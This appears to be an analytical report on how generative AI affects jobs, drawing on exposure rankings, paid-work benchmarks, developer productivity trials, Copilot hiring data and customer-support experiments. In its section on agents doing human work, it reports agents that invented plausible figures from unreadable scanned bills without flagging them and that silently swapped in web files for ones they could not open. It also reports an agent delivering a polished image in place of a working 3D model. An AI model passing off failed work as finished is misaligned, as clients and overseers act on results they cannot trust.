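| Ranking | Most exposed | No exposure found |
|---|---|---|
| Beta, human raters | Survey researchers (84%), writers and authors (83%), interpreters and translators (82%), public relations specialists (81%), animal scientists (78%) | 34 occupations, including dishwashers, short-order cooks, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics |
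| Beta, GPT-4 as rater | Mathematicians (100%), blockchain engineers (97%), court reporters (96%), proofreaders (95%), correspondence clerks (95%) | The same 34 |
| Observed exposure | Computer programmers (75%), customer service representatives, data entry keyers (67%) | 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards, bartenders, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics |

The lists agree at the bottom because cooking and repair are physical work. They differ at the top mainly because a task can be easy for AI and still rarely appear in Claude's records. For example, the raters marked authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic reports that it has not seen Claude used for this. Legal limits, special software requirements and the time people spend on checking can all hold back use. Across computer and mathematical occupations, the ratings suggest that LLMs could speed up 94% of tasks,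 while Claude's recorded use covers 33%.

Programmers' lead is probably also partly due to the usage data coming from Claude, which is popular for coding. A company that automates its bookkeeping with another supplier's model doesn't appear in Anthropic's records. Customer service representatives rank second largely because their main tasks increasingly appear in traffic from companies that have connected Claude directly to their own software. This is closer to replacement than an employee chatting with an assistant, though the records don't show whether these companies employ fewer agents as a result.

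Observed exposure also measures only which tasks AI covers, not how many hours people spend using it, as Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* They cite surveys of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 between late 2024 and mid-2026. As a share of all working hours, respondents used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% and saved 1.4% to 2.2%. A programmer with 75% coverage may therefore use AI for most kinds of task and still spend most of the day without it. The surveys would miss systems that run with no employee present, which matters more for support than for programming.

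### Tests on paid work

Researchers test the quality of AI's work, which task ratings and usage records don't measure, by giving AI agents the kind of assignment that a client or employer would pay for. AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out many steps on their own.

OpenAI built one such benchmark, GDPval, from tasks in 44 occupations. The tasks are digital and mostly don't involve coding, and industry experts judge the finished work. OpenAI also built an automatic grader, but it agrees with the experts less often than they agree with one another.

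The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs an adapted version, GDPval-AA v2, and reports results as Elo scores, a chess rating system based on who beats whom. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons. According to the newsletter article *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 1,861, more than 100 points ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. In September, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI describes it as the state of the art in professional work (*GPT-6 Astra*). GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have scored lower because it stopped working sooner.

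Elo scores have a serious drawback for employers because they rank models against one another. A model can gain 100 points and still not work well enough for a firm to do without the employee.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them found through Upwork. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, the time it took and the price paid. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, videos, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average price was $633. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

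When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, as reported in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The later leaderboard of Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, shows these leaders:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 21.25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.83% |
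| Fable 5.1 | 17.92% |

The top two agents differ by only one project out of 240. The rise since 2025 is far too large to be chance, though part of it comes from better test conditions. The newer agents could use more than 30 professional programs, had up to 24 hours per project, and worked with a separate AI critic that sent poor work back for revision.

The budget for Fable 5 was capped at $150 per project, compared with $50 for most models. If every project had used the full budget, each acceptable one would have cost about $950, well above the average price of a professional's work. Most projects finished below the cap, so the true figure was lower, but neither figure includes the cost of checking deliveries to find the one in five or six that is good enough to use.

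An AI judge can't yet do that sorting. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it until its pass rate for older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model the client had ordered was crude and malformed. Catching this requires opening the 3D file, and the judge was no better at using the software for that than the agents it graded. Firms therefore still face high oversight costs in visual work, even as the AI's output starts to look professional.

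### Why whole projects are harder

Fable 5.1 passes fewer than one in five freelance projects, but it completes 99.1% of long software tasks from public projects on SWE-Bench Pro V2, another Scale Labs benchmark. Both sets of tasks are demanding, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap.

Agents fail at whole projects partly because a client needs every part to be right. If a project has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole project succeeds only 60% of the time. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall on projects that take a professional longer. Agents finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a fast game, which a skilled person does quickly. The type of work therefore seems to matter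 more than the number of parts.

Another likely cause is the kind of feedback available during the work. A coding agent can run the program, read the error and try again. An agent designing a ring has to check its own drawing for faults, and Fable 5 missed that the prongs holding the stone were badly made. Scale Labs analysed the failures of earlier agents and found that the most common problems were poor quality, in 45.6% of failed projects, and incomplete work, in 35.7%.

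Benchmark tasks also come with most of the preparation done. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark. They concluded that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not show that AI can do a whole profession. An employee often has to find out what the customer wants, ask a colleague for a missing file and notice when a request conflicts with an earlier decision.

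The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In an earlier attempt by Epoch's Anson Ho, AI had failed every task. Hong (2026) then tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

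A score of 65% is worth less to an employer than it sounds, because the work misses about a third of the requirements and someone still has to find and fix the gaps. The firm saves most of the wage if that takes ten minutes, but it may save nothing if the missing third is the analysis that the rest depends on. Epoch is also a small research organisation with unusual work, so a company that processes insurance claims could get quite different results.

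### Fast, cheap and often wrong

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) recorded people and agents doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers hired 48 freelancers, three per task, and ran four agents on every task. Programs checked the results at several stages.

On tasks that both agents and freelancers completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average. An open-source agent cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with another, or 96.2% and 90.4% less. However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

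Checking and redoing an agent's work reduce the saving from its low price. Suppose a firm uses the $2.39 agent, pays a person a fifth of the freelancer's price to check each result, and has a freelancer redo half of them. The average cost is then about $20, so the firm saves 20% rather than 90%. If only one result in ten needed redoing, the firm would save about 60%. The models in the study are now old, and current ones fail less often, but checking is a large part of the cost in both cases.

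Some failures were also hard to spot. One agent that could not read the amounts on scanned bills invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without flagging them. Others could not open the files they were given and used files from the web instead. A person who gets stuck will usually tell the client. An error that looks like finished work costs the firm more than an obvious failure, because the firm may act on it before anyone checks.

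Wang and colleagues also found that freelancers who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while freelancers who gave it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because of the time they spent checking and debugging. This fits the idea that complementary use pays back sooner than automation, but the groups are very small. Only about a quarter of the freelancers used AI, and a quarter of those, roughly three people, used it for automation.

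In a small follow-up, a person helped an agent with a data analysis task it had failed. The person found the right files and the agent did the analysis. Together they finished 68.7% faster than the person alone. A firm that divides work this way still needs the person, but for less time per task.

### Developers, support staff, clerks and managers

The three kinds of evidence cover the main groups of office workers unevenly. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, counts the occupations in each job family that a set of 29 public benchmarks covers. An occupation counts as covered if at least five prompts test one of its tasks, regardless of how well AI does on them.

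| Group | Task ratings | Recorded use | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Very high: 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs | Programmers first, at 75% | Near-perfect scores on specified coding tasks; benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations in the family |
| Support staff | High: 90% of tasks in office and administrative jobs | Second, much of it through companies' own software | The Remote Labor Index leaves out customer service |
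| Clerks | High: same 90%; GPT-4 gave correspondence clerks 95% | Data entry keyers third, at 67% | Benchmarks cover 21 of 51 office occupations, including support |
| Managers | Uncertain: raters disagreed on typical tasks | Not among the top three | Benchmarks cover 21 of 56 management occupations |

The evidence is strongest for developers in every column, partly because AI companies build for them and test on their work first. Programming was the skill most strongly associated with a high beta in 2023. But an occupation's title can be a poor guide to exposure. A programmer who turns written specifications into code does mostly what the benchmarks measure, while a senior developer may spend the week deciding what to build and working out why the old system keeps failing.

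For support staff and clerks, the task ratings and usage records agree, but few tests cover whole pieces of paid work. The Remote Labor Index excludes all projects that involve talking to the client, so it leaves out customer service. Data entry is easier to judge because a second reader can check the entries against the source. The invented numbers in the scanned bills show that a firm would still need to do this check.

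Managers' exposure is the hardest to rate. Much of a manager's week goes to meetings, negotiations, and decisions that by rule or custom call for human judgement, and human raters and GPT-4 tended to disagree about how exposed these tasks are. Financial managers were among the five occupations with the most variable scores. A manager's reports and schedules may be as exposed as a clerk's, but no ranking measures how the manager's job changes when AI takes them over.

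### From exposure to job loss

An average score also does not show how the exposed tasks fit together in a job. Some economists treat a job as a set of linked tasks in which doing one badly spoils the result, and Anthropic cites work by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb suggesting that employment in such jobs may change only once AI has reached every task. Menaka Hampole and colleagues argue that higher average exposure lowers the demand for labour, but that this effect can be offset if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because the worker then has more time for the others.

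Whether a job is cut may also depend on how many people in the firm do it. If AI took over the account questions that fill 35% of the hypothetical agent's day, a company with 100 such agents could divide the remaining work among 65 of them, before allowing for time spent overseeing the AI. A shop with one agent would still need that agent. Call centres and data entry departments employ many people who do the same work, whereas a team usually has one manager. A moderately exposed job in a large department may therefore be cut before a highly exposed job that only one person in the firm does.

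A job that machines are able to do can still be safe for decades if the machines cost too much. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings. Drivers and warehouse workers are highly exposed by this measure. Yet robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. LLMs cost far less than robots, so the effect on office jobs depends more on the cost of checking and correcting the output, and on how much more customers buy when the price falls.

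The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slightly slower growth for jobs with higher observed exposure. For every 10 percentage points of extra coverage, projected employment growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 points lower, while beta alone shows no such relationship. Both the exposure measure and the projections are estimates, however, and Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. They also cite an earlier ranking that classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs were still growing at a healthy rate.

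## Software developers: experiments and delivery records

Programmers rank first in observed exposure, and their work leaves an unusually detailed record. Most teams keep their code on GitHub or a similar service, which logs each step:

- A commit is a small saved change to the code.
- A pull request is a proposal to add a finished piece of work to the shared code, usually after a colleague has reviewed it.
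- A release is a version that users can install.

Researchers can count all three before and after developers get an AI tool. The counts are easy to misread, because AI can increase the number of commits without improving the software or getting it to users sooner.

### The first company trials

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three trials of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the trials in 2022 and 2023 with a combined 4,867 developers, choosing at random who got Copilot first. At the time, Copilot suggested the next few lines as a developer typed.

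Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects consistent with the data, runs from about 6% to 46%. It is wide partly because developers complete no pull requests in many weeks, and partly because few of those offered Copilot signed up at first. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Microsoft then ended its trial early because developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot.

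Recent hires and junior staff seemed to gain the most from Copilot. That could make them more attractive to employers, or it could mean that Copilot did the part of their work that was easiest to replace.

### A slowdown in early 2025

The number of pull requests can rise just because developers split their work into smaller pieces. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by fixing the tasks in advance and timing each one. They ran the trial at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

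Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each of the 246 tasks was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Change in task time when AI was allowed | |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
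| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured result runs from +2% to +39%. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept.

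The developers knew these projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, many of them unwritten. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to show which of these factors mattered, and they say AI might well speed up work on new or unfamiliar code.

The models in the trial are now far out of date, so the 19% is weak evidence about current tools. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured result is more useful to an employer. A firm that relied on these estimates would have entered a 20% time saving in its payback calculation, when AI had actually slowed the developers down.

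### Developers who won't work without AI

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, including AI agents. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. For the returning developers, AI cut task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it cut task time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

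Both intervals include zero, but the true gain was probably larger than either estimate. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, so the trial lacked the people who expected the most from AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

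In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, a total of 4.3 hours out of 20, or 21.5%. If the developer withholds the three tasks where AI helps most from the experiment, the measured saving is only 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably kept some developers away regardless of what they expected from AI. Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the gain.

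### Reported speed and reported value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026, as trials became harder to run. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, even though the dashboard hardly matters. An employer deciding how many people it needs should care about the gain in value, since it would never have paid anyone to spend two days on the dashboard.

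Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

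Records of finished work have a similar weakness, because they include work that people would not have done without AI. METR had an AI model estimate how long an experienced software engineer would have needed, without AI, for tasks that seven of its staff did with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. Epoch AI used a similar method on 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they completed work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Both organisations treat their figures as upper bounds because people would have built less without AI.

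### The steps AI does not speed up

Developers also spend time finding out what users need, reviewing colleagues' code, tracing faults and going to meetings. Suppose coding takes up a share s of the work and AI makes it k times faster. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − s) for everything else plus s/k for the coding. The whole project therefore runs faster by a factor of

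1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With s = 0.3 and k = 3, the project takes 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 of the old time, so it runs 1.25 times as fast. The table gives other values.

| Coding's share of the work (s) | Coding twice as fast | Three times | Ten times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

The first row is probably closest to an ordinary company. In *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, Dubach cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code accounts for 25% to 35% of the software development process. At s = 0.3, even instant coding would speed up the whole process by less than 50%.

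The estimated gain depends on whether s is measured before or after AI arrived. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours a day in meetings and four hours coding with AI, which makes the coding four times as fast. METR puts the overall gain at 2.5 times. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours, 16 of them coding, so s is 0.8 and the formula also gives 2.5. If coding had filled half the day before AI, s would be 0.5 and the gain only 1.6 times. The higher figure holds only if all the extra code was worth writing.

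If a team of 100 developers works 25% faster, 80 of them could produce the same software. Whether the firm cuts the other 20 jobs depends on how much more software it wants. Many companies have a long list of features and repairs they never get to, and a faster team may do more of them. The firm also can't take all 20 jobs from people who only write code, because the remaining staff have to cover the same meetings, reviews and customer requests.

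The formula assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but faster coding can lengthen them by giving reviewers more to read. If coding is 30% of the work (s = 0.3) and becomes three times as fast (k = 3), the whole gain disappears when the other 70% takes about 29% longer.

### From commits to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain in coding reaches users. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026 and compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. This avoids comparing adopters with people who were using AI elsewhere undetected.

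Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work alone. The next table gives the combined effect of all three kinds of tool at each stage of production.

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
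| Releases | 1.3 |

The further a stage is from typing code, the smaller the increase. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As a rough check, if coding speeds up 2.8 times and the whole process 1.3 times, the formula gives coding a share of about 0.36, just above Bain's range.

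Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

Developers chose when to adopt these tools, so some may have started using them at the beginning of a busy project. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and found no similar jump after developers adopted tools without AI, which makes this explanation less likely. The data come mostly from public projects and leave out the internal software that many corporate developers write.

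### Review time, defects and AI bills

Much of the evidence from inside companies comes from vendors that sell software for measuring engineering teams. These vendors have data that academics rarely get, but they benefit when managers worry about bottlenecks.

Faros AI tracks 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), its data for May 2026 showed individual developers still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents (failures in software already in use) per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains.

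*The State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), from another vendor, DX, covers more than 500 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. AI generated 52% of code, up from 34% one quarter earlier. The typical pull request nearly doubled in size as AI use grew, and reviews became slower. Developers found the code easier to understand than in the previous quarter but were less confident that a change wouldn't cause a failure.

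DX estimates that AI saves its users four to six hours a week. For a team of 100 people, that equals the working time of about 10 to 15 of them. But the share of time that teams spent on new features, rather than maintenance and overhead, did not rise. Teams may have spent the saved hours reviewing larger pull requests, or doing more of every kind of work in the same proportions as before.

Dubach reports that DORA, a Google programme that studies software delivery, linked AI use to slower delivery in 2024 but faster delivery in 2025, and to less stable software in both years. These are associations across teams, and well-run teams may both adopt AI sooner and deliver more.

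Spending has risen much faster than any measure of output. The median organisation in DX's data spent about $44,000 on AI in the latest quarter, up from about $1,500 in the same quarter a year earlier. At that rate, it would spend $176,000 a year, roughly the cost of employing one experienced US developer. That would be a small expense for a department of 200 people, but in a team of five, the AI would have to replace one person to pay for itself.

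On 1 June 2026, GitHub began billing all Copilot plans by the amount of text the AI processes, according to AI Central's *The Agentic Bill Comes Due*. An agent that reads a large body of code, writes a change, runs the tests and tries again can process far more text than a tool that completes a single line. A firm working out the payback period can therefore no longer treat the AI fee as a fixed price per developer.

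Some drawbacks appear months after the savings. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in these projects with the change over the same period in 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt Cursor.

In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 41%. Both increases lasted. He et al. also found that projects slowed down after warnings and complexity had built up, which would explain part of the lost speed.

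Half of these projects had three contributors or fewer, and few small projects review code as strictly as a bank or an airline does. Newer agents may also write cleaner code. Still, a company that judged the tool by its first month would have seen nearly all of the benefit and little of the downside.

### Rewriting a whole program

The gain was much larger in one big rewrite in 2026. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript, a common language for websites. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that the 535,496 lines of code would have taken a small team a full year. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

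He did not just ask the AI to rewrite the program:

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude saved the result as a guide.
2. He tested the process on three files.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude then translated 1,448 files in parallel. Two further copies checked each piece of work, with instructions to look only for faults.
4. None of the new code ran at first. Claude fixed about 1,600 errors in roughly 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*
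5. Claude kept correcting the program until it passed Bun's existing tests.

Sumner watched the process throughout. When copies of Claude started overwriting each other's work, he had the instructions changed instead of repairing the files by hand.

Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000, based on Anthropic's public prices. If a small team means four engineers paid $200,000 each, the AI cost about a fifth of their wages. Willison also notes that Claude Code has used the new version since June.

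A rewrite suits AI because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Nobody has to interview users or choose between features, so coding and testing make up nearly all of the work and s is close to 1. Bun also had a test suite with a million checks, written in a third language, so the same tests worked on both versions. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects code with many of the kinds of memory errors found in the old version. The tests and the compiler made the new code easy to check, which is rarely the case for a new product.

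The new code also follows the old structure closely, so the team can still navigate it. A company that asked AI to redesign a program at the same time would lose that advantage and many of its tests.

It is harder to say how many jobs such a rewrite replaces. Sumner writes that going a year without improvements for users was not realistic, and that the plan had been to tighten the rules for writing Zig. Without AI, Bun would have kept its old code and hired no team to rewrite it, so the $165,000 bought a more reliable program but did not save a team's wages.

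### Hiring after firms adopt Copilot

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,414 large firms, which together employ 38% of US programmers, to find out whether AI coding tools change how many developers a firm employs. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub.

Raymond and Dillon used the dates of firms' contract reviews with GitHub to estimate how Copilot affected hiring. All the firms were already GitHub customers, and GitHub had scheduled their next reviews before it launched the business version of Copilot in January 2023. Large firms find it easier to buy new software at a review, so firms with early dates tended to adopt Copilot sooner, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Simply comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't would be misleading, because the buyers had hired much faster during the technology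 boom of 2021. That comparison makes Copilot appear to reduce hiring by 10% and also to raise the number of technical staff by 7%.

A year after their review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for a review. The table gives the other differences.

| Technical staff, a year after the review | Difference |
|---|---|
| New hires | −7.6% |
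| Open job adverts | −14% |
| Departures | +2.9%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Total employed | −1.6%, not distinguishable from zero |

The average firm had 823 technical employees and hired about 18 a month, so the drop is about 16 fewer hires a year. Firms did not take longer to fill the jobs they advertised, which suggests that they wanted fewer people rather than had trouble finding them. Hiring fewer people costs a firm no severance pay, unlike layoffs such as Block's.

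The 7.6% is an average over all reviewed firms, although only about one in five had adopted Copilot because of the review. If those firms account for the whole difference, their hiring must have fallen by much more. Raymond and Dillon estimate a 29% drop at those firms, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. The evidence that hiring fell is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much it fell at a typical adopter.

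Most of the reduction fell on junior staff in the jobs with the most coding. Among firms that adopted because of the review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. The experienced engineers firms hired had about 1.3 more years of experience than those hired before. Junior developers had gained the most from Copilot in the trials at Microsoft and elsewhere, yet firms hired fewer of them. One possible reason is that a senior engineer with Copilot can do the routine coding that used to go to a junior colleague.

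Two further checks make a general hiring freeze an unlikely explanation. Contract reviews before 2023 had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after the launch did not reduce the hiring of accountants. The wider downturn in technology still had a large effect. At firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of staff to 1.8% between early 2022 and the end of 2024.

*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, published in *Contemporary Economic Policy*, reports the opposite result. Firms that adopted Copilot were 3% to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, and entry-level hires accounted for most of the increase. *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, Probabl's interview with Mar Carpanelli, one of the study's researchers, gives the entry-level figure as 6.6%.

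The two studies measure different things. A large firm can hire at least one engineer every month and still hire fewer in total. Raymond and Dillon found no clear change in the chance of making at least one technical hire. The journal article compares adopters with similar firms that did not adopt, but fast-growing firms may have been more likely to buy Copilot. Raymond and Dillon's use of contract dates deals with that problem better, so their result deserves more weight.

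The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions. Agents that write whole pull requests could reduce junior hiring further, or make software cheap enough that firms start more projects and need more people. Junior developers who can't get jobs at large firms may also find work at smaller companies, so total employment of young developers could fall by less than hiring at these large firms.

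## Customer support and office staff: field experiments

Junior developers gained the most from early versions of Copilot, yet large firms that adopted it hired fewer of them. Customer support also raises the question of whether firms hire fewer of the workers AI helps most. Output is easier to measure there because companies log how long each contact takes, whether the customer returns with the same problem and how the customer rates the service.

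In replacement trials, AI serves the customer and a person steps in if it fails. Complementary trials, in which AI suggests replies to an agent, are only indirectly relevant to jobs, because the effect depends on how many agents a firm needs once each works faster.

### AI that suggests replies

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 agents who supported a large company's business software. The company gave them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It suggested replies during each chat, which agents could edit or ignore. Because the company introduced the assistant in stages, the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it, although the order was not random.

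Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30%, and assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted ones with more than six. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before getting it, so they had probably learned from it. Newer agents with the assistant also quit less often.

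A later trial found much smaller gains. In early 2024, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 recently hired agents at Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. A randomly chosen group got an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1% and raised ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change.

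The effect was small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would shorten chats by about 4%. Taobao's chats are also short and follow standard procedures, so there is less to gain than in software support. Among the best-rated fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers contacted support again. These agents handled several chats at once, and with the assistant they spent longer away from each one.

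If the number of contacts stays the same, a 15% gain lets about 87 agents do the work of 100, while a 1.1% gain saves about one job in 100. A firm that uses the better-known 15% figure in its own payback calculation could overestimate its savings by a factor of ten.

### What faster novices mean for jobs

A tool that helps novices most can give firms a reason to hire them instead of paying more for experience. Suppose a novice earns $15 and resolves two issues an hour, while an experienced agent earns $21 and resolves three. Each issue costs the firm $7.50 in wages with the novice and $7.00 with the experienced agent. If the tool makes the novice 30% faster and doesn't help the experienced agent, the novice's cost per issue falls to $5.77.

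Customers ask for little more support when it becomes cheaper to provide, so a firm whose agents work faster mostly needs fewer of them, unless it decides to offer better service. The remaining agents are also easier to replace, because a new hire with the tool catches up with them within months.

The tool can also threaten novices in another way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that such systems may capture how the most productive agents work and pass it on to the others. Once the software can reliably write the replies those agents would give, the firm may no longer need a person to send them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought firms might hire more novices or look for more powerful systems that replace workers altogether. They had no data on wages or total hiring at the company, so their study can't show which happened there.

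### An AI that interviews job applicants

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran one of the cleanest tests of replacement with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits for other firms. Applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines were interviewed either by a human recruiter or by an AI voice agent, which told them at the start that it was an AI. Both followed the same interview guide. A human recruiter then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whether to offer the job, so the AI replaced recruiters only in the interview.

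According to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the firm received 70,884 applications and randomised 67,056 of them. The main comparison covers the 53,660 of these applicants who could not choose their interviewer.

The AI raised the share of applicants who received an offer from 8.70% to 9.73%, a 12% increase, although the firm's recruiters had predicted that it would do worse. The share who started the job rose by 18%, and the share still employed after a month by 17%. Recruiters gave higher scores to applicants whom the AI had interviewed, so more lenient scoring could explain the extra offers, but it can't easily explain why more of these people started work and stayed. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

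The AI covered slightly more of the required topics and prompted applicants more consistently. It had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI. Of the applicants offered a choice, 78% picked the AI, and they tended to have lower test scores than those who picked a person.

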